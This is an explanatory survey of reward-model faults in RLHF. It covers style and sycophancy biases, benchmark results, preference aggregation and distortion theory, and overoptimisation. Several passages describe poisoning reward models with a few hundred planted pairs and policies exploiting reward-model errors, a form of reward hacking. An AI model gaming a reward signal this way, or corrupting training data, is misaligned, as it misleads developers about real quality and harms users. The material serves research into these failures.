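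Training on larger subsets of another dataset, from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, narrowed the gap. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, a realistic amount given that InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts alone would have produced at least 198,000 pairs. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed strikingly, although their developers had used a technique meant to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

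These experiments test two dimensions of value in small models, mostly with one-word answers. They use LoRA, a training method that changes the model only through a small set of added weights and may preserve more of the base model than full training would. Still, the matched design rules out the raters as the cause.

### Length, bold text and lists

Longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win human comparisons. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined 49,865 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones, and lists in 38.8% and 31.7%. These counts don't prove that people like formatting, because better answers may also be longer and contain lists.

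One test of reward models isolated the effect of formatting by comparing answers with copies that differed only in having one kind of formatting removed, using 200 pairs for each kind. If bold text had no effect on the score, the bold version would score higher in about half the pairs. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, scored it higher in 95.5% of them. The figure was 68.5% for lists and 15% for emojis. These biases match the direction of small differences in the model's training data, where bold text and lists were slightly more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones (2.4% against 1.7% for bold) and emojis were slightly less common (0.5% against 0.6%).

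A high win rate does not show that the reward model exaggerated a slight preference, because it measures only how often one version scores higher, not by how much. Suppose raters would choose the bold version of an answer 55% of the time. A reward model that had learned this exactly would score the bold version 0.2 points higher on every pair, so its win rate would be 100%. To show that a reward model exaggerates a preference, researchers would have to compare the size of its score gaps with the proportion of people who choose each version.

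Zhang and colleagues also deliberately added a formatting bias to training data. They started with about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every example that contained that formatting. They then added a few pairs in which the answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one always won, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
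|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The experiment used between roughly 100 and 500 planted pairs. So little contamination is enough because nothing else in the data bears on formatting, so the reward model learns from the planted pairs that the formatted answer wins. In that sense the reward model worked correctly, and the fault is in the data. Deleting suspicious examples isn't a complete remedy, because it discards a lot of useful data, and Zhang and colleagues found that the resulting models were worse.

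### When style and substance conflict

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style can outweigh a mistake in a reward model's scores. Pairs that differ only in formatting can't show this, because neither answer is better. In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 when the wrong sentence also had an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

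The benchmark covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote both a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. In the "normal" comparisons, the correct and incorrect answers share a style. In the "easy" comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the "hard" ones, the incorrect answer does.

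Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average of the nearly 40 models tested. It was right on 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. On hard mathematics and code, it was right only 28.4% and 30.7% of the time. The 46.6% is this one model's result on the hard comparisons, although the paper's abstract describes it as the average performance of state-of-the-art models. Seven of the top 20 models scored above 50% on the hard comparisons. One model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, scored 69.4% on the hard comparisons and only 57.5% on the easy ones, so it apparently favoured shorter and plainer answers.

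The drop from normal to hard comparisons is good evidence that style affects the score, because the content of the answers stays about the same. But style may influence the raters too. RM-Bench counts the correct answer as the better one, and someone who doesn't know much quantum mechanics might also choose the longer sentence about the cat. A reward model could reproduce that person's choices perfectly and still do badly on RM-Bench.

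*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also uses correctness as the standard for most of its questions, but makes it harder to score well by guessing. It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. In five of the six subject areas, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The areas include factual accuracy, mathematics and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

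The sixth area, Ties, has questions with several right answers, like "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct color above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. This tests for arbitrary preferences among right answers, which ordinary accuracy can't reveal. A reward model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would teach the policy to say "red" every time.

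The table shows two generations of one company's scalar reward model, with two general-purpose language models as judges for comparison.

| Model | Type | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 73.1 | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 |
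| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 |

The two Skywork models are both scalar models built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The first learned from roughly 80,000 comparisons and the second from 26 million. The second scores 11 points higher overall and nearly 24 points higher on precise instructions. The company may have changed other things as well, but because both models compress preferences into a single number, much of the older model's weakness evidently had another cause.

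Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models and found that in some areas the base model mattered more than the preference data. In mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat Llama-based reward models ten times larger. Qwen's instruction-tuned models are also strong at mathematics, which suggests that a reward model can reward correct solutions only if its base model can recognise them.

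### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the hardest of these faults to attribute to the reward model, because people often like being agreed with. An overly flattering update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, became a standard example of preference training gone wrong.

To separate the raters' preference for agreement from what the reward model adds, researchers would have to measure both on the same pairs of answers. Suppose a user claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer agrees, the other politely corrects the user, and they are equally long and well written. If 55% of raters choose the answer that agrees, a faithful reward model should score it 0.2 points higher. If the reward model scores it 1 point higher, it predicts that 73% of raters would choose it, so the reward model has added 18 percentage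 points. If most raters choose the correction but the reward model still scores the answer that agrees higher, the bias toward agreement comes entirely from the reward model.

*From Lists to Emojis* examines whether people, reward models and an LLM judge favour answers with an affirmative tone. In the Chatbot Arena data, 7.3% of preferred answers had one, compared with 6.5% of rejected answers, so people may lean slightly towards it. The reward models show no consistent lean. With the rest of the answer held fixed, FsfairX scored the affirmative version higher in 59.5% of pairs, while two others, ArmoRM and OffsetBias, did so in only 28.5% and 30.5%. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, favoured the affirmative version in 88.75% of pairs. On this evidence, replacing a reward model with that judge would worsen the bias towards an affirmative tone.

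*SEAL* looked at positive sentiment, which is also related to flattery. Revel and colleagues took 1% of the hh-rlhf pairs and had a small language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite the answers in a different tone while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the original human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the answer humans had rejected rose by 13% if the chosen answer became less positive, and by 12% if the rejected answer became more positive.

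Tone can change a reward model's ranking, although the effect is modest. Part of the effect appears to come from the raters, because the reward model put more weight on positive sentiment after training on hh-rlhf than before. However, the raters never judged the rewritten answers, and their preferences might have changed too. An affirmative or cheerful tone is also milder than endorsing a false belief, and either can occur without the other. For example, a reply can open with "Certainly!" and then correct the user. These results make it plausible that raters reward some agreement, but they don't establish that reward models reward it more than raters do.

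### Which faults belong to the reward model

Several of these faults would remain without the reward model. DPO would learn from the same planted formatting pairs, the same arbitrary labels in hh-rlhf, and the same records about minority groups, in which a word and an insult appear together. An LLM judge that had never seen the data would avoid these particular errors but may make similar ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored the version of an answer with bold text higher in 89.5% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs.

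Replacing the reward model wouldn't remove the base model's faults, because a DPO-trained policy starts from a language model with the same leanings, and an LLM judge is a language model too. Standard RLHF may be somewhat worse, because the base model's values can enter through both the reward model and the reference model. Developers can reduce the problem by choosing a different base model or collecting more preference comparisons.

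To find faults that come from reward-model training itself, researchers need to give the same comparisons to a reward model and to an alternative. In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues compared reward models with DPO policies trained on the same datasets, using each policy's implicit reward as its score. The table gives the percentage of RM-Bench comparisons that each got right.

| Training data | Scalar reward model | DPO, with reference model | DPO, without reference model |
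|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

DPO's implicit reward did better every time, by 2 to 5 points. This supports the critics, since the data can't explain the difference. But the difference is much smaller than the best reward model's 28-point drop when the wrong answer had the better style, and both methods scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. DPO's advantage also depended on subtracting the reference model's probabilities. Without that step, it did worse than the scalar reward model on all four datasets.

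Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found a bigger difference with deliberately harmful data. They trained Skywork's V2 reward model, and separately used DPO to train the Llama model it was built on, with 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice in which the label favoured the harmful answer. Then they tested each on 799 new pairs from eight areas, including law, sport and home repairs. Before this training, the reward model never scored the harmful answer higher. It did so in 87.6% of the new pairs after training on the medical advice, and in at least 95.5% after training on the financial advice. The rate for the DPO model rose from 24.8% to 66.8% and 71.2%, respectively. With Qwen as the base, the gap was wider, at over 90% for the reward model and about 30% for the DPO model.

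The percentages for the two methods measure different things. The reward model's are based on which answer it scored higher, while the language model's are based on which answer it assigned a higher probability per token, which depends on its original training as well as the 1,000 pairs. The reward model had also already been trained on 26 million comparisons, and the language model had not. Developers want some of this sensitivity, because a reward model that changes quickly in response to bad labels can also change quickly in response to good ones.

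A harmless control in the same experiment gives clearer evidence of a fault in reward-model training. Puri and Prakash trained the reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical advice in which the politer answer won. The average margin by which it scored sound advice above harmful advice fell from 37 points to 3. After the training, it scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of pairs, although nothing in the new data had favoured harm. The model's representations of the two kinds of answer also became much more alike at the last token, which determines the score. The language models they trained with DPO on the harmful pairs showed no such convergence.

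A developer who downloaded one of the corrupted reward models might not notice the problem. The models trained on harmful advice lost only about 5 points overall on RewardBench 2 and still scored higher than Skywork's unmodified Qwen model.

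## One score for people who disagree

A reward model with none of these faults could still misrepresent its raters, because it has to give each answer one score even when they disagree.

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a biscuit recipe. Answer A includes a list of allergens and answer B leaves it out. The 19% of users who have a food allergy value A at 1 and B at 0. The other 81% slightly prefer the shorter answer, so they value B at 0.1 and A at 0. Each user $i$ chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model:

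$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[u_i(A) - u_i(B)]\big)$$

Here $u_i$ is the user's utility, the value that user gets from an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The steepness of choice, $\beta$, measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. (It is not the KL coefficient, which is also written $\beta$.) With $\beta = 5$, users with an allergy pick A 99.3% of the time, and the others pick it 37.8% of the time. A therefore wins $0.19 \times 0.993 + 0.81 \times 0.378$, or 49.5%, of all comparisons.

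A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons scores B about 0.02 points higher than A. That small gap would fit someone who barely cares which answer they get, but nobody in either group is like that. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this person a "mythical user". A policy trained to maximise the score, with no KL penalty, would always choose B and leave out the allergens, even though B's average utility is only 0.081 and A's is 0.19.

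This happens because users' choices don't shift in proportion to how much they care. With a utility gap of 0.1, a user picks their preferred answer 12 percentage points more often than chance, and with a gap of 1, 49 points more often. The users with an allergy have ten times as much at stake, but each has only four times as much influence on the result. If they made up 20% of users, A would win.

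### The distortion ratio

Gölz and colleagues measure this loss with the distortion ratio, which they borrow from the theory of voting. For a training method $f$,

$$\text{distortion}(f) = \max_{\text{populations}} \; \frac{\text{average utility of the best allowed policy}}{\text{average utility of the policy that } f \text{ produces}}$$

The best allowed policy is the one a developer would choose if they could see everyone's utilities. It must stay as close to the reference model as the policy that $f$ produces. A ratio of 1 means the method loses nothing, even in the worst case. In the recipe example, a method that always picks B has a ratio of 0.19/0.081, or 2.35.

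Calling this a loss assumes that a strong preference should count for more than a weak one, which is a moral judgment. Someone who thinks each user should have one equal vote could say that B is the right answer, since 81% of users prefer it. The ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility. If every user got another 0.5 in utility from having any recipe at all, their choices would be the same, but the ratio would fall to 0.69/0.581, or 1.19. Because everyone has the same $\beta$, a rater who clicks carelessly also looks the same as one who has a weak preference.

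### Why RLHF picks the Borda winner

With more than two answers, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for a Bradley–Terry model that can give each answer any score.

The proof uses a property of the best fit. For each answer, the predicted share of wins must equal the actual share:

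$$\sum_y \mu(y)\,\sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) = \sum_y \mu(y)\,p(x \succ y)$$

Here $\mu(y)$ is how often developers draw answer $y$ for comparison, and $p(x \succ y)$ is the share of choices in which people prefer $x$ to $y$. An answer counts as winning half its comparisons with itself. The right-hand side is the Borda score of $x$. The left-hand side depends on $x$ only through $r(x)$ and rises with it, so the answer with the highest Borda score also has the highest reward. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning moves all the probability to that answer.

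A Borda winner can be an answer that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups who want summaries. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. The third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries both have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium. But medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, because two of the three groups mildly prefer it in each pairing. The fitted reward therefore ranks medium first.

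The ranking can also change with the mix of answers in the dataset. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two groups compare three answers. When the third answer makes up 2% of the answers drawn for comparison, the second answer ranks highest. At 4%, the first answer does, although the second still wins more than half its comparisons with each of the others and has the highest average value. More data wouldn't change this, because the example already assumes an infinite amount.

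They found the same pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. With utilities estimated for three political groups, Borda count ranked a middling option first, but a modest change in the sampling put a different option first. They picked this question to illustrate the problem, so the result doesn't show how often it occurs.

### What any method can guarantee

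Some distortion is unavoidable if each user supplies only one comparison. Suppose 19.9% of users have an allergy, so that A wins exactly half its comparisons with B. Suppose also that there are hundreds of other recipes without an allergen list, all worth the same as B to everyone. Every pair then splits 50–50, so a method that uses these records could find the recipe with the list only by luck. The ratio in this case is close to 2.48, and it rises to 2.53 as the majority's preference weakens and the minority shrinks to keep the split even.

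In general, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a ratio below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

If each user supplies two or more comparisons, a method could in principle do better by using the connections between one person's choices. The lower bound still holds for RLHF and for any other method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer head to head.

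For RLHF without a KL constraint, they prove that the ratio is at most the square of this bound but must be worse than the bound itself. Their formulas give the following values.

| $\beta$ | Chance that a user picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lower bound for every method | RLHF without a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
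| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

The ratio gets worse as people choose more reliably, because inconsistency is evidence of how much they care. Someone who picks B 62% of the time probably has a weak preference, and someone who picks it 99% of the time has a strong one. If everyone always picked the answer they liked more, even by a tiny margin, strong and weak preferences would look the same.

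Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might pick their least preferred answer over their favourite 1% of the time. That gives a $\beta$ of about 4.6 and a lower bound of 2.34, which they consider reasonable for a worst case. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about as often as people would if the typical score gap were around 1.6, but $\beta$ corresponds to the largest possible gap, so it could be much higher.

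### How a KL constraint makes it worse

A KL constraint can leave only answers that the reward model scores inaccurately, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$.

Gölz and colleagues show this with three kinds of answer, A, B and C. In their example, $\beta = 5$ and a 93.7% majority values C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. The other 6.3% value B at 1 and the others at 0. C appears about 600 times as often as A or B in the comparison data, but the reference model almost never writes it. The constraint therefore prevents the policy from using C much and leaves the policy to choose between A and B.

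Nearly all the comparisons involving A or B are against C. B beats C 6.9% of the time, because of the minority, and A beats C only 4.8% of the time. The reward model therefore scores B higher than A, and the gap implies that people would choose B over A about 59% of the time. They would actually choose A over B 69% of the time, but comparisons of A with B are so rare in the data that they hardly affect the fit.

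RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to B, which has an average utility of 0.063. Answer A would have given 0.187, about three times as much. With $\beta = 10$, the same construction gives A an average utility of 0.1 and B only 0.00045, a ratio of about 220. The ratio grows so fast because the minority can be very small and still put B ahead. Its share is $10/(10+e^{\beta})$, which shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{-\beta}$. (The proof sketch in the paper's main text is missing the minus sign, but the full proof has the correct share.)

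### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method that doesn't give answers individual scores. They train a preference model, which takes two answers to a prompt and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. (Anthropic used the same name for an ordinary reward model.) Then they look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

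$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a game between two policies. Each writes an answer, and its payoff is the chance that people prefer that answer to the other policy's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can raise its payoff by changing while the other stays the same. In practice, the current policy plays against a mixture of itself and its starting point, or against an average of its past versions.

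A preference model can represent cycles, which no set of scores can. Munos and colleagues give an example in which people overall prefer the second answer to the first, the first to the third, and the third to the second. Each preference comes from a different group, and the groups are nearly equal in size (32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8%). RLHF gives all the probability to the first answer, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes would switch it all to the second. The Nash policy gives the three answers probabilities of 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%, and the same change would shift these probabilities only slightly.

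Nash learning also meets the lower bound on distortion exactly, with or without a KL constraint. Since both players have the same options, the equilibrium policy must win at least half its comparisons against any allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues combine this with a limit on how far utilities can move a win rate. If $U$ is average utility, then

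$$0 \;\le\; P(\pi_{\text{Nash}} \succ \pi_{\text{best}}) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left[\tfrac14\,U(\pi_{\text{Nash}}) - \ell\,U(\pi_{\text{best}})\right], \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}{\beta}$$

The $\tfrac14$ is the sigmoid's steepest slope, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. Rearranging gives a ratio of at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals the lower bound and is 2.53 at $\beta = 5$. The Borda winner may never have beaten the best answer directly, since it only needs a higher average win rate against the other answers. The proof for RLHF therefore has to use the same limit twice, which makes its upper bound the square of $1/(4\ell)$.

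In the three-answer example, Nash learning avoids RLHF's mistake because it compares A with B directly, and people prefer A. But it doesn't help in the recipe example. Answer B wins 50.5% of its comparisons with A, so the equilibrium is still to always leave out the allergens, and the ratio is still 2.35. Nash learning has a better worst case than RLHF, but it can still ignore a minority with a lot at stake.

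Munos and colleagues suggest that developers could start with an LLM judge and refine it on human comparisons. The guarantee applies only if the refined judge's probabilities match the share of people who prefer each answer. A probability of 0.6 may just reflect the judge's uncertainty about which answer is better, and whose standards the judge applies is a separate question.

### DPO has the same distortion

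Removing the reward model doesn't remove any of this distortion. Gölz and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF have the same ratio in their setting. DPO uses the same loss as the reward model, so if the policy can represent any distribution over answers, DPO's best-fitting implicit rewards match the reward model's best-fitting scores. With the same KL coefficient, the two methods then arrive at the same policy. Shirali and colleagues reach the same conclusion separately, and all their examples are about DPO.

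Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO (identity preference optimization) as an alternative to DPO. IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption but uses the Borda score as its objective. Nash learning avoids the problem in the three-answer example because it keeps information about pairs. DPO and IPO reduce that information to one value per answer, and a pointwise LLM judge also gives each answer a single value.

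### How far the assumptions hold

Gölz and colleagues didn't train any language models. Their results are all theorems about the worst case, and a typical population may lose much less. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that RLHF ranks answers correctly by average utility if, roughly, people's disagreement follows the same random pattern for every answer. The recipe example breaks this condition because people's values for A range from 0 to 1, while their values for B differ by only 0.1.

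The exponential result requires comparison data very different from the reference model's answers. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from models that had not been through reinforcement learning, so the mismatch there was probably much smaller. The mismatch could be larger for a developer who downloads a public dataset of answers from many other models. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF's ratio can get when developers draw the comparisons from the reference model itself.

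The Borda result also assumes that developers draw the two answers in each pair independently. If they don't, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any $\beta$. The proof uses a chain of answers in which each one narrowly beats the one before but has a lower average utility. For example, with $\beta = 5$, the first answer is worth 0.333 to each of three equal groups. The second is worth nothing to one group and 0.488 to each of the other two, so its average is lower, at 0.325, but it wins 50.9% of comparisons. If the data almost always compare neighbours in the chain, the scores rise at every step, and RLHF picks the last and worst answer. Gölz and colleagues worry about this for Chatbot Arena, which fits scores to comparisons in the same way to rank models, and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

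Their analysis also covers only one prompt at a time, with unlimited comparisons. Real datasets contain many prompts with a few comparisons each, so a reward model has to generalise across prompts, and none of the bounds cover the resulting errors. This matters at least as much for Nash learning, because a preference model has to be accurate on pairs of answers, and there are far more pairs than answers. Gölz and colleagues give bounds for limited data, but these get weaker as the rarest answer gets rarer, and almost every answer a language model could write is extremely rare.

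### Hidden context

Disagreement between people is one case of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. Their example is a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the reward model's input doesn't identify the rater, the model learns to give information about the grant a low score, although a minority of users depends on it.

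They also prove that no method can always recover average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. In their model, people always pick the answer they value more, so the choices don't show how much more they value it. They don't think average utility is always the right goal, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie, because a rater who wants one answer to win can help it by marking its closest rival below answers that nobody likes.

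Hidden context can arise even when people agree, if developers combine comparisons made under different instructions. Half the comparisons in the hh-rlhf dataset record which answer was more helpful and half record which was less harmful, but the reward model doesn't receive that label. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

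One study compared ordinary reward models with a distributional one, which outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. Developers can then score the answer by the average of that range or, to be cautious, by a value near the bottom.

| Reward model | Comparisons used | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
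| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score failed about half as often as the ordinary model trained on both kinds of comparison, but its agreement on helpfulness was two points lower. The improvement came from the caution, since the average score did worse than the ordinary model. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide range of possible scores, so its lowest plausible score is poor. The study didn't train a policy on the scores, but the result suggests that developers can reduce this distortion by changing the reward model's output.

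### Basic rules that the fitted scores can break

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward models against rules from voting theory instead of trying to measure utility. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to rank one answer above another if every rater prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking the reward model could produce agrees with the majority on every pair, the model produces that ranking.

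They prove that fitting a reward model with Bradley–Terry, or with any of a wide class of similar losses, can break both rules when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of an answer's features. Changing one answer's score in a linear model also changes others, so the best overall fit may rank a pair of answers the opposite way from everyone. If the model can give each answer any score, it always satisfies Pareto optimality but can still go against the majority.

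Real reward models fall in between. Their last layer is linear, but training usually changes the rest of the language model too, as Liu and colleagues describe. Ge and colleagues' result applies most directly when developers freeze the language model and train only the last layer.

Ge and colleagues also construct a rule for fitting a linear reward that satisfies both requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a practical algorithm that breaks them less often than linear Bradley–Terry fitting, but making it efficient for large numbers of answers is an open problem. Near-copies of an answer can also shift a Bradley–Terry ranking, much as showing the original more often would. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes earlier work that corrects this by reweighting the loss. All these fixes keep the reward model but change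 how developers fit it.

### Learning who prefers what

If anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information, developers can record more about the raters. Shirali and colleagues show that even pairing each comparison with another by the same person helps, because developers can then add a correction to DPO's loss that brings it closer to average utility.

Suppose a member of every group judges every pair of responses. Shirali and colleagues give a loss for training the policy directly, without a reward model, that would then find the best policy with enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all the groups agree. They prove that no direct loss can use the other pairs and still guarantee finding the best policy. To use all the data and keep that guarantee, developers would have to train a separate reward model for each group and average the scores, which takes more training and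 storage.

Other researchers have tried to find the groups from the choices themselves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that choices between two answers may not be enough to separate the groups, and that comparing three answers at a time could help. They alternate between guessing which group each rater belongs to and training a policy for each group. A developer who can tell the groups apart doesn't have to use one policy for everyone. In the recipe example, the best single answer has an average utility of 0.19, but giving the allergen list only to the users who want it would raise the average to 0.271.

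## How optimisation magnifies a reward model's errors

A reward model's mistakes matter more once a policy trains against it, because training favours high-scoring outputs, and some of the highest scores are mistakes. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked a language model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", sampled many answers, and kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. This method is called best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of answers.

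With n = 10, the winner was "A sponge", which the reward model scored at 0.23 and a much larger model, standing in for human judgement, scored at 0.48. With n = 100, the winner was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the reward model scored at 0.90 and the larger model at −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and here the winner improved again at n = 30,000, to an answer about potholes. The pattern is much clearer when averaged over many questions.

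### Why a search for high scores finds mistakes

An answer can get the top score because it is very good, because the reward model overrates it, or both. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the top-scoring answer out of 100 will have a score of about 3.5 but a true quality of only 1.8. A perfect judge would pick an answer with an average quality of 2.5.

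In this simple case, true quality still rises as the search widens, but only half as fast as the score. Errors of this kind waste effort but can't make the answers worse. Quality can fall only if the reward model makes larger errors on unusual answers. For example, it might keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping, as with the kettle answers.

An accuracy test can miss errors like these. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the policy's answers has a quirk that earns it a very high score it doesn't deserve. Only about 0.2% of random test pairs will include such an answer, so the reward model's measured accuracy will hardly change. But a best-of-1,000 search has a 63% chance of drawing at least one such answer, and will pick one if it does.

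Reinforcement learning can make the policy produce only responses with a quirk that the reward model overrates, even if the quirk originally appeared in just 1 in 1,000 responses. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty for this change is only 0.05 × ln 1,000, or 0.35 points, so the change increases the total reward if the quirk adds more than that to the score. Karpathy's example of an assistant that answers with a string of "the"s is an extreme case.

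Testing on new prompts doesn't solve the problem either. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting because the policy earns higher scores even on prompts it never trained on, but those scores no longer track what users want.

### The gold-judge experiment

Measuring the rise and fall of true quality takes many human judgements, which are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" judge in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold judge.

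In this design, the labels have no noise or disagreement between raters, so any gap between the proxy's score and the gold score comes from the proxy's own limits, such as its size or the amount of training data.

The proxy scores kept climbing, while the gold scores rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning (RL):

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

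$R$ is the gain in gold score over the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and $d$ measures how far the optimised policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{init}}$. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures the early benefit of optimisation, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. (This $\beta$ is neither the KL coefficient nor the steepness of choice.) Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

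The best-of-n curve is a parabola. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it's easy to work out how far a given search has gone. Suppose a particular reward model's peak is at n = 100. The formula then gives these values:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold gain, as a share of the peak |
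|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 56% |

Searching over ten answers already gives most of the benefit, and a developer who went on to 60,000 would lose nearly half of it while the proxy score was still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results at 60,000.

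The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. RL moves the policy much further than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked more alike, and RL's gold score rose somewhat higher before declining.

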